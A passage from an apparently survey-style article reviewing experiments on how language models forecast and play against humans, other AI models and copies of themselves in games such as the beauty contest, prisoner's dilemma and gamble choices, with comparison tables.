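| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.77 | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.93 | 0.43 | 95% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.95 | 0.60 | 80% | 20% |
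| People | 0.70 | 0.71 | 66% | 45% |

GPT-5.2 predicted much less cooperation from the player with the competitive face but defected either way, which is what a selfish player should do in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated either way. Only Gemini 3 Flash changed both its prediction and its choice, and each of its percentages comes from only ten games. The face barely changed what the people in the comparison expected, but they cooperated less when it was competitive.

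It isn't clear that reasoning caused the difference between the two groups of models. The groups also differ in training, as de Melo and colleagues point out, and the reasoning models had to explain every choice, whereas the older models did so only in separate runs. The older models also seem to have understood the task less well. In a variant where cooperating earns more whatever the co-player does, they cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time and still reacted to the faces, while the reasoning models always cooperated.

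De Melo and colleagues also ran what they call a belief-learning analysis, which finds the simple rule, such as always cooperating or copying the co-player's last move, that best fits a model's choices. It doesn't recover the model's expectations. Against a generous co-player with an unknown reputation, the best fit for all three reasoning models was to always cooperate, except that when the face was competitive, GPT-5.2's play fitted a rule of cooperating until the first defection and never cooperating again. The face may have made GPT-5.2 warier, but many different expectations are compatible with the same rule.

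The cooperative and competitive faces both looked angry when the model exploited the co-player, so the gap between them must come from when each showed joy and regret rather than from anger. In some explanations, though, models treated anger as a warning. After defecting against a cooperator, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that it expected retaliation because of the co-player's anger and competitive reputation.

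People don't always react to a co-player's facial expression either. In *Fairness, not Emotion, Drives Socioeconomic Decision Making* (2024), human responders in an ultimatum game accepted fair offers much more often than unfair ones, but the proposer's expression made no significant difference.

*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) studies anger in price negotiations between models. Buyers prompted to be angry got steep concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers closed more deals with smaller concessions. The sellers may have conceded because the buyers were angry, but the prompt also changed how the buyers behaved, so which side caused the negotiations to fail is hard to tell.

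Other studies examine emotion in the model making the decision. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models refused unfair offers more often when prompted into a sad or disgusted state, and *Outraged AI* (2025) tests whether models' own reported emotions lead them to pay to punish selfish players. Neither experiment measures how models expect others to react. A model could behave angrily without expecting anger from anyone else, although its own refusals could shape its forecasts if it predicts others by imagining what it would do itself.

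None of this work compares emotional humans with emotional AIs. De Melo and colleagues could do so by showing models the same faces but describing the co-player as an AI. This would test whether models treat a machine's anger as a less serious warning than a person's. To find out whether models expect the anger, a researcher would have to ask them to predict which face will come next.

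## How accurate are the predictions about humans?

Suppose a language model joins a large group of people in the two-thirds beauty contest, and the people's guesses average 37. If its task is to play as a typical person would, its guesses over many runs should average about 37 and vary about as much as people's do. If its task is to forecast the group's average, it should answer 37. If it is trying to win, it should guess about 24.7, two-thirds of 37.

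A model that guesses 24.7 every time plays excellently but imitates a person poorly. Researchers often score a model on one of these tasks and draw conclusions about another. They let the model choose for itself, compare its choices with people's, and treat any difference as a mistake in the model's beliefs about people. Only a forecast of what people will do measures those beliefs directly. A guess made to win reveals them if the model best-responds to them. A model's own choice reveals very little about them unless the model is trying to imitate someone.

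### Forecasts of human gambles

The largest test of forecasts involves people choosing between gambles, without a co-player. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (2025, first released in 2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five models to predict which of two gambles a person would take, for example $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. They compared the predictions with human choices in 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They define a perfectly rational player as one who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value.

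When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they predicted that people would almost always choose the gamble with the higher expected value. Judging by the error figures, GPT-4o predicted this choice in about 97 per cent of problems. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, whereas people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61.

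The question may have made these forecasts look more extreme than the models' underlying estimates. If a model can give only one answer and estimates that 60 per cent of people will take the first gamble, it should name the first gamble every time. But Liu and colleagues also asked for the percentage of people who would take each gamble, and the forecasts' correlation with expected value fell only slightly, so the models seem to have overestimated how rational people are.

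Reasoning made the predictions more rational without making them much more accurate. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, its predictions correlated 0.41 with expected value and 0.60 with human choices. With written reasoning, those figures rose to 0.93 and 0.64. When answering immediately, it seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems and treat every prize as equally likely. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, it predicted less rational behavior, and those predictions were closer to what people chose.

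People make a similar mistake about each other. Liu and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which Faro and Rottenstreich found that people expect others to be less swayed by risk than those others actually are. People who avoid a gamble predict that others will avoid it too, but less strongly.

A second experiment compared how people and models interpret choices someone has already made. Participants in an earlier study had seen 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, someone who takes one sweet and gives up two others probably likes it more than someone who gives up only one. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were close to the rankings expected if the person choosing is nearly rational. The correlation fell to 0.87 when the items were electric shocks.

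So models may have picked up a common human assumption about other humans. Liu and colleagues suggest the assumption could also come from editing, which removes mistakes and fallacies from much of the text that models learn from. They did not ask people to forecast the same gambles, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's error was larger or smaller than a typical person's.

No later study appears to have repeated the forecasting test with newer models. The closest work measures what the models choose for themselves. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models and ran a matching experiment with people. Reasoning models tended to choose rationally, and describing the outcomes as gains or losses made little difference. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. *Sparks of Rationality* likewise found that models which reason before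 answering maximise expected gains by default.

The 2024 models' own choices were similar to their forecasts of people's choices. When GPT-4o chose in place of a participant, its choices had a 0.90 correlation with expected value, almost as high as its forecasts did. If newer reasoning models also base their predictions of people on what they would choose themselves, those predictions will also be too rational. But a model can predict that people will avoid losses without doing so in its own choices, so this needs to be tested on the newer models.

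In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), GPT-4 forecast how much people would give away in the dictator game, where the recipient has no say. In a meta-analysis of 616 such experiments, people gave away 28.3 per cent on average. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the amounts would cluster around three values, but it was imprecise about how many people would choose each.

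### Guesses in the beauty contest

Alekseenko and colleagues tested five models in 16 recreated beauty-contest settings, six of which have exact human averages for comparison. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, the model's average guess was lower than the human average. They conclude that the models play in a more sophisticated way than people do and tend to expect more sophistication from their competitors.

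The data support the claim about play better than the claim about competitors, since even a model that predicted the human average perfectly should guess below it to win. The table also lists the winning number for the four settings with large groups. The human averages come from Nagel's 1995 experiment and a later one by Grosskopf and Nagel, as reported by Alekseenko and colleagues.

| Human players | Fraction of the average | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
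|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students of various subjects | 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students | 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audience | 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Of the 20 model averages, 18 are below the human average, so the models nearly always guess too low to match people. Only 11 are below the winning number, so as attempts to win, the guesses are too high almost as often as they are too low.

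If GPT-4o was trying to win, its guesses imply that it expected averages of 41, 33, 39 and 31. The actual averages were 27, 37, 29 and 19, so GPT-4o would have underestimated how deeply people reason in three of the four settings. On the same assumption, Llama 4 Maverick overestimated it in all four, and the average it expected in the standard game with Nagel's students was more than 30 points too low.

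We can't be sure which reading is right, because the prompt described how to win but also seemed to encourage imitation by giving the model the same skills as its opponents. The prompt also didn't mention a prize, which Alekseenko and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the guesses.

The table leaves out two settings with only two players, because the lower guess always wins in them. Students guessed 35.6 on average and conference audiences guessed 21.7. Against students, the models' average guesses were between 18.7 and 26.0, so they would usually have won.

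Kim's prompts are easier to interpret because they contain no instruction for the model to match its opponents. The typical guess of 20 against humans implies a predicted average of 30. The average in Nagel's experiment was about 37, so the models moderately overestimated how deeply humans reason. On the level-k scale, which starts at 50, an average of 37 is about 0.7 steps of reasoning and an average of 30 is about 1.3, so the error is roughly half a step.

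The error almost disappears with a different group of students. Grosskopf and Nagel's economics students averaged 29.3, which makes 19.5 the winning number and 20 a nearly perfect guess. A guess of 20 would be too high against their conference audience. Kim's prompts specified only "humans", so there is no single correct average to judge the models against, and an error of half a step is within the ordinary differences between groups of people.

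### Matching an average by accident

A model can also match the human average without understanding people. Alekseenko and colleagues ran their settings on Llama models of five sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1 in Nagel's one-half game and 34.1 in her two-thirds game, both within 3 points of the students' averages. But it guessed 33.1 against the game theory audience, who had averaged 19.0. The 3-billion-parameter model came within 2 points of the human average in Nagel's two-thirds game. In the one-half game, it guessed slightly higher than it had in the two-thirds game, while people guessed about 10 points lower.

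The five main models also did well at predicting changes between settings. All of them guessed lower both against more sophisticated groups and when the fraction fell from two-thirds to one-half.

The models were less accurate about the effects of emotion. In the original experiment, angry people chose higher numbers than people in a neutral state, while sadness had little effect. All five models guessed higher when the prompt described an angry group, but four also did so for a sad group. GPT-4o's average rose from 23.4 in the neutral condition to 30.3 with sad players, nearly as high as its 31.9 with angry players. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed higher with sad players than with angry ones. If these guesses are predictions about people, the models correctly predict that anger makes people reason less deeply, but wrongly predict a similar effect for sadness. However, the prompt placed the model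 in the same group as the sad players, so it may have been playing the part of a sad person instead of predicting what sad people would do.

Variation also matters if a researcher wants to use a model in place of a group of people, and the models' guesses varied much less than people's did. In Nagel's two-thirds game, the standard deviation of each model's 50 guesses, including GPT-4o's, was between 2.6 and 7.2. It was 17.3 among the 72 students in the three-player game run by Barak and Costa-Gomes.

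### Cooperation across 121 games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for models as imitators of people. It uses data from more than 500 people who played two-player games at a Barcelona games festival in 2014. Each player received 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. The payoff for defecting against a cooperator ranged from 5 to 15, and for cooperating with a defector from 0 to 10, which made 121 different games.

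Some of these games were prisoner's dilemmas and some were stag hunts. Others were snowdrift games, in which a selfish player should do the opposite of what the co-player does, or harmony games, in which cooperating is best whatever the co-player does.

Three small open models played each game 20 times. The table compares their cooperation rates with people's and with the Nash equilibrium. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error that Cera Palatsi and colleagues report.

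| Player or theory | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical error per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | n/a | n/a |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Llama's choices were closest to people's, while Qwen's were closer to the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93. Mistral's matched neither well. The Nash equilibrium predicts the average cooperation rate almost exactly but still has the largest error, because it greatly overestimates cooperation in some games and greatly underestimates it in others.

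The earlier analysis of the festival data explains why. It divided the players into types:

- Optimists (20 per cent) cooperate if mutual cooperation pays more than defecting against a cooperator.
- Pessimists (21 per cent) choose the action with the better worst case.
- Envious players (30 per cent) cooperate only if doing so can't leave them behind the co-player.
- Trustful players (17 per cent) always cooperate.
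- The remaining 12 per cent follow no clear rule.

In a prisoner's dilemma, only the trustful players and perhaps half of those with no clear rule cooperate, which is about 23 per cent of players. In a harmony game where a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector, every type with a rule cooperates, and cooperation rises to about 94 per cent. If the lone cooperator earns less, the envious players stop cooperating and the rate falls to about 64 per cent, even though a selfish player should still always cooperate. Llama's choices showed the same drop.

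When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama to reply with a single letter, its choices were close to random. The match with people appeared only after the team had Llama reason through the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to discard answers that contained errors or contradictions. They also rewrote the instructions several times, partly because models kept playing to beat the other player when only their own points mattered.

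These are sensible ways to make sure a model understands a game. But the researchers already had the human results, and they chose Llama as their main model because it fitted those results best. The correlation of 0.89 is therefore probably higher than the same procedure would achieve on games where the human results are unknown.

Cera Palatsi and colleagues have set up that test. They had Llama play 320 further games with a wider range of payoffs and preregistered a comparison of its choices with those of future human players. In the new games, Llama mostly cooperates when a lone cooperator earns at least as much as a lone defector, whatever the other payoffs are. Nobody has yet run these games with people, so these predictions are untested. *General Social Agents* (2025) similarly tunes its prompts on the original human data from the 11–20 money request game, then uses them to predict play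 in new variants.

Even a successful test would be little evidence of what Llama predicts people will do, because it chose its own moves in every game and nobody asked it how many humans would cooperate. When researchers have asked models for such forecasts, the answers have varied widely. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3-mini the same instructions. GPT-4o predicted that 67 per cent of second movers would return cooperation and o3-mini predicted 6 per cent, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

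### When partners change

A second study of small open models, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), had much less encouraging results. It compared five models with people who had played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners were shuffled. The drop makes sense, since a player who won't meet the same partner again has less to gain from building trust.

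None of the models reproduced it. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. Falcon and Gemma cooperated more than 87 per cent of the time in both, and Gemma's rate fell the most of any model's, from 93 to 88 per cent. Llama and Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

However, the comparison is not quite fair to the models. With shuffled partners, people met other people who were also losing trust. The model played against an agent without a memory, and the prompt gave it no history of a particular opponent. Two copies of a cooperative model can keep cooperating because neither meets a defector. Each condition was also a single run of 100 rounds, so Phi's rise could be partly due to chance.

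Gao and Raffo tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen as Cera Palatsi and colleagues. Qwen played close to the Nash equilibrium in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' games, which in a single-round prisoner's dilemma means defecting, but it never defected in Gao and Raffo's study. Repetition or the answer format could explain some of this difference. Gao and Raffo required a reply of exactly one character, and Llama had chosen almost at random with that kind of prompt in the other study. A small model may need room to reason before answering if the rules are to affect its choices.

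Models can also respond too strongly to a change in the rules. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that people and models both cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma that might continue than in one with a fixed end. But models cooperated more even when the stated chance of another round was zero, which makes it a one-round game. They seem to have reacted to the mere mention of future rounds.

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that such differences arise because models retrieve the textbook solution to familiar games from their training data, while people fall short of it because their ability to compute is limited. This fits Llama 4 Maverick's near-zero guesses in the beauty contest, but it doesn't fit a model that cooperates in every round of a prisoner's dilemma. Teo's own survey of the literature also finds that models are often more generous and cooperative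 than people, although the textbook solution for a selfish player is neither generous nor cooperative. Even a model that knows the textbook solution could forecast that people will depart from it. The survey is a poor source for human averages because Teo marks some of its figures as coming from web searches, including a comparison of 65 per cent cooperation for GPT-3.5 with 37 per cent for people.

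### People who know they are playing an AI

All of these comparisons use people who were playing against other people. A deployed model will often face people who know it is an AI, and they may play differently.

In Barak and Costa-Gomes's beauty contest, students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against chatbots, and the share choosing 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent. Because a player's own guess counts towards the average, the best guess in a group of three is four-sevenths of the two co-players' average. A model facing two such students should guess about 16.6 if they think they are playing people, and about 13.1 if they play as they did against the chatbots. A model that relied on the usual data from games between people would guess too high in the second case.

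The size of the shift is uncertain because the students always played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played the chatbots. In one of the four sessions, the game against students was also the first task in the session. Without that session, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros is more robust, but it becomes only marginally significant.

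The students who chose 0 because they expected the chatbots to reason their way to the equilibrium also greatly overestimated their opponents, much as GPT-4o overestimated the rationality of people choosing gambles. Both chatbots, versions from 2023 or earlier, had chosen 50. Guessing 0 still won, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50.

The best evidence on cooperation comes from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most against GPT-5.2 and some against each other. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted five rounds on average. Some participants could chat with their partner before the game or before every round. The table shows the study's results beside other human averages for the prisoner's dilemma. Payoffs differ between studies, so small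 gaps between rows from different studies mean little.

| Setting | Partner | People cooperated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | people | 37% | Affonso, from meta-analyses |
| 100 rounds, same partner | people | 56.1% | Gao and Raffo, from Montero-Porras and colleagues |
| 100 rounds, shuffled partners | people | 28.5% | Gao and Raffo, from Montero-Porras and colleagues |
| Repeated, no chat | GPT-5.2 | 49% | Anwar and Georgalos |
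| Repeated, chat before the game | GPT-5.2 | 84% | Anwar and Georgalos |
| Repeated, chat before every round | GPT-5.2 | 85% | Anwar and Georgalos |
| Repeated, chat before every round | people | about 77% | Anwar and Georgalos |

A single conversation before the game raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points. When both AI and human partners could chat, cooperation differed between them by only 8 points, a gap that was marginally significant and faded in later games. Information about whether the players can talk would therefore improve a model's forecasts of human cooperation more than information about whether the person has been told their partner is an AI.

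Whether the partner is a human or an AI may matter more when players cannot chat. Anwar and Georgalos did not test people playing each other without chat, so their 49 per cent has no direct comparison. They cite earlier research on single-round games in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human would, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. If that still holds, the 37 per cent average is too optimistic a forecast for a model whose co-player knows it is an AI.

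A cooperation rate also leaves out what people will do if the model defects. When people could chat before every round, 40 per cent of those playing another person appeared to follow tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Against GPT-5.2, nobody appeared to follow it, and 40 per cent cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent against a person. These estimates are rough, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look the same when the partner never defects.

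Whether a selfish model should cooperate or defect depends on whether the person plays tit-for-tat or cooperates unconditionally. In this game, each player earns 30 points a round if both cooperate and 17 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 37. Over five rounds, the average length of a game, always cooperating earns 150 points against either kind of person. Always defecting earns 105 points against someone who plays tit-for-tat (37 in the first round and 17 in each of the other four) and 185 against someone who cooperates unconditionally. A model could therefore correctly predict that a person will cooperate in the first round and still choose badly if it is wrong about how that person will respond to its moves.

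## How accurate are the predictions about other AIs and copies?

Twelve of the models in Kim's beauty contest lowered their typical guess to 0 when the prompt called their co-players "other AI models", which suggests that they expected the other AIs to guess 0 too. This expectation can be checked against the guesses that 28 AIs made in the same experiment under that label.

The 28 mean guesses that Kim reports, one per model, average 8.6. If all 28 models had entered one contest, which they did not, the winning number would have been about 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a mean guess of 5.25, would have come closest, and a model that guessed 0 would have lost. These figures, like those in the table, are calculated from the published means.

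| Models in the contest | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Only the 12 that drop to 0 against AIs | 1.6 | 1.0 |

A guess of 0 loses to any guess between 0 and twice the winning number, which is 11.5 for the full group. Several Claude models usually guess between 5 and 9, so 0 would rarely win. Removing the three models with the highest guesses doesn't change that.

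Guessing 0 is right only when nearly everyone else guesses 0 too. The twelve models in the last row average 1.6 mainly because they occasionally guess high. If eleven of them guessed 0 and one guessed 20, the winning number would be 1.1 and the eleven would share the win, but a newcomer who guessed 1 would beat all twelve.

The models were right that AIs reason further than people. The AIs' average guess of 8.6 is about 4.3 steps of reasoning down from 50, compared with less than one step for Nagel's students. But the twelve models expected AIs to guess 0, which was too low, and GPT-4o expected an average of 22.5, about 14 points too high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical guess of 5 implies that it expected an average of 7.5, about a point too low. The models that changed their guesses most between humans and AIs were therefore not the best at predicting AIs.

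The label didn't specify which AIs the other players were, though. A model that assumed they were like o1 and GPT-5 would have been nearly right to predict 0.

### Cooperation depends on which AI it is

Affonso's comparison of 25 models across 38 games suggests that knowing a co-player is "another AI" helps more with prediction in some games than in others. The models varied less in games that reward coordination than on a score of strategic depth that combines the beauty contest with similar games. Their success rates in the coordination games ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.06, compared with 0.11 for strategic depth.

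The depth score combines results from five games, so it can hide large differences in one of them, like those in the beauty contest above. One of the five, the 11–20 money request game, also looks broken. As Affonso describes it, both players receive what they ask for only if their requests add up to 20 or less, but each request must be at least 11, so the total is always at least 22.

The models differed far more in how often they cooperated. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent, a 48-fold difference. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 Nano's rate is close to zero. The rates also combine ten games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The two models faced different opponents, since Claude Opus 4.6 played only against scripted strategies, such as always defecting, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. Among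 the 16 models that played one another, the highest rate was 56.8 per cent, which is still 38 times GPT-5 Nano's.

In the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated every time and GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.4 per cent of the time. No one had seen a move yet, so the opponents' play can't explain the difference.

A forecaster who knows only that the co-player is one of these 25 models could sensibly predict the average cooperation rate, 39 per cent. That forecast would be off by 16 points on average and by more than 30 points for six of the models. Knowing the developer helps only somewhat. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, but its two smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time.

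The version matters even more for OpenAI and Google models. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A model trained on a lot of text about an older version could therefore be badly wrong about its successor.

A model's cooperation rate, even when known exactly, leaves out much of what a co-player needs to know, such as how the model responds to the other player's last move and what it does in the final round, when nobody can retaliate. The table shows these behaviors for some models.

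| Model | Cooperates overall | First round | After the other cooperates | After the other defects | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
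| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds, then always defected in the tenth. A co-player who expected the tenth round to be like the others would have been exploited. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 22 per cent of the time after a defection but only 14 per cent of the time after cooperation, so anyone who expected it to return favours would have been wrong.

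The figures for the larger models are less certain because each played a given opponent only once in each game. The prompts also called the co-player "another player", and the models might behave differently if the prompts said it was an AI.

These results could be used to score models' forecasts, although Affonso didn't ask for any. A researcher could ask one model how likely another, named model is to cooperate in the first round. If a model answered 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, its average forecast would be almost exactly right, but each forecast would be about 50 points off.

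### Why a copy should be easier to predict

Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If two copies also get the same prompt and choose without any randomness, they give the same answer. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that such copies always win simple games that reward matching answers and always lose simple games that reward different answers.

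In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, two copies that always make the same choice can only both cooperate, for 3 points each, or both defect, for 1 point each. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. According to causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its choice causes, so defecting is still better because neither copy can influence the other. According to evidential decision theory, a player should also treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Suppose the copies match with probability $m$, and when they don't, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is then worth $3m$ and defecting is worth $5(1-m) + m$, so cooperating is better when $m$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

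Real copies match less reliably, because models usually pick their answers partly at random. Suppose a model cooperates with probability 0.7 on a certain prompt. Its copy also cooperates with probability 0.7, regardless of what the first model chooses, so the two make the same choice with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$.

If the model already knows that it cooperates 70 per cent of the time, one choice gives it no further evidence about its copy. The choice is informative when the model is unsure how often it cooperates. For example, a model might assign equal probability to cooperating 90 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of the time. Before choosing, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 0.5. If it then cooperates, it should raise that probability to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$.

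It is harder for a model to predict a copy from its own behaviour when the two have different roles. In the ultimatum game, the proposer decides what to offer and its copy decides what to accept, so the proposer has to predict what it would accept as the responder. Prediction is also harder when the copies have different contexts, such as separate instructions from two users. In a repeated game, one random difference in their moves is enough to make their contexts differ. If one copy cooperates and the other defects, they read opposite histories in the next round and may then behave quite differently.

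Ballestero and colleagues tested the effect of chance by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Copies agreed more often at the lowest temperature in every version of the experiment. They agreed less often at the highest temperature, but that decrease was not statistically significant.

The beauty contest shows how a model can mispredict its own copies. Claude Opus 4.1 guessed 7.2 on average against "AI models like you", which implies that it expected them to average 10.8. If it took the phrase to mean copies of itself, which would also average 7.2, it underestimated them by exactly one step of reasoning. A model that thinks it is playing its copies makes this mistake whenever it guesses above 0. Of the 28 models, only o1 guessed 0 every time, as a correct forecast of its copies would require.

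### Matching a copy and differing from one

To test how well copies coordinate, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 models to name something in each of 12 categories, such as cities, colours or letters. In one version, any valid answer was accepted. In another, the model won if it gave the same answer as "another LLM", and in a third it won if the answers differed. Each model answered each question 50 times in each version, without seeing its other answers. A separate group of 301 people did the same tasks with human partners. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

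| Pair | Any answer will do | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The copies agreed 72 per cent of the time when they were rewarded for matching, but they already agreed 58 per cent of the time when they had no reason to think about anyone else, so most of the agreement comes from similar habits. The reward raised agreement by 14 points, slightly less than the 17 points it added for people, although the copies had less room to improve.

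Three models matched their copies less often when they tried to. Claude Sonnet 4's match rate fell from 89 to 79 per cent, and those of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 fell by 4 or 5 points. The matching prompt included an instruction to think thoroughly, which the plain version didn't, so the extra reasoning may have made their answers more varied. These models would have matched more often if they and their copies had given the first answer they came up with.

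Copies had more trouble when they needed to differ. Many chose something unusual, but their copies reasoned the same way and chose it too. When the models had to name a letter that their partner wouldn't, 33 per cent of answers were Q, and when they had to name a city, 17 per cent were Ulaanbaatar. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

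A model that expects its copy to reason as it does should choose at random, because any rule for finding an unusual answer will lead both copies to the same one. The models could do this fairly well when told to. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12 per cent. The models therefore had plenty of answers to choose from and could randomise to some extent, but often didn't unless told to.

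Two further versions changed the co-player label from "another LLM" to "another person" or to a person using "an identical copy of you". Neither label significantly changed average agreement. The copy label raised agreement by 1.7 points when the goal was to match and lowered it by 2 points when the goal was to differ. However, the copy label significantly helped models without extended reasoning when the goal was to differ.

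The labels had a clearer effect on the reasoning traces. Ballestero and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort the traces by whom the model seemed to think it was facing, with eight categories ranging from certainly human to a copy of itself. Among traces that mentioned the co-player's identity, the most common category was an LLM under the original label, a copy under the copy label and a human under the person label. The models generally seem to have believed the prompt. The results don't show what models assume about an unidentified co-player, because every version with a co-player identified it.

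Models told that they faced a copy also wrote more about choosing at random when they needed to differ, which is the right strategy. When they needed to match, they wrote more about answers that stand out to anyone trying to coordinate, and less about what their partner would find obvious. The results may have changed so little because the same answer can work well with both another LLM and a copy.

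The small effect of the "another person" label is harder to interpret. The measure of success was still how often a model agreed with itself, so it can't show whether the model predicted people's answers. For example, when the models were trying to match another LLM, 98 per cent of their answers to the car question were Toyota. Among people trying to match each other, 47 per cent named Ford and 23 per cent named Toyota. A model that correctly predicted people's answers would switch to Ford, but if all its copies switched too, their agreement rate would stay the same.

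### Models told that they are playing themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* ran its public goods game with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B. Two players each received 10 points per round. The game multiplied their total contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally, so each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player.

The prompt described each model's co-player as either "another AI agent" or the model itself, by name. It also instructed the model to prioritise the common good or its own payoff, or gave no goal. In the first two experiments the claim of self-play was false, because GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama played Qwen.

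The second experiment used reworded prompts that no longer repeated the co-player's name every round or asked the models to explain their reasoning. For games in which both players had the same goal, the table shows how many more points per round the models contributed when told they were playing themselves.

| Model | Common good, first experiment | Common good, second experiment | Own payoff, first experiment | Own payoff, second experiment |
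|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first experiment, models told to maximise their own payoff gave more to a supposed copy, possibly because of how they expected the copy to act. A player normally loses 0.2 points for each point it contributes, but it gains overall if the co-player responds by adding more than a quarter of a point. A selfish model that expected its copy to do whatever it did would therefore contribute everything.

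The drop among models told to prioritise the common good is harder to explain this way. Every contributed point adds 0.6 to the players' combined total, whatever the other player does. A model that cared only about the total would therefore contribute everything against any co-player. The paper suggests that these models may have been wary of defection, which would make sense if they also disliked being exploited.

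Some of the gaps in the first experiment were already 2 to 3 points in the opening round, so they can't be only a reaction to the other player's moves. But the effects nearly disappeared in the second experiment, and some changed direction. The wording, the reminders and the request for reasoning all changed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which change caused the difference.

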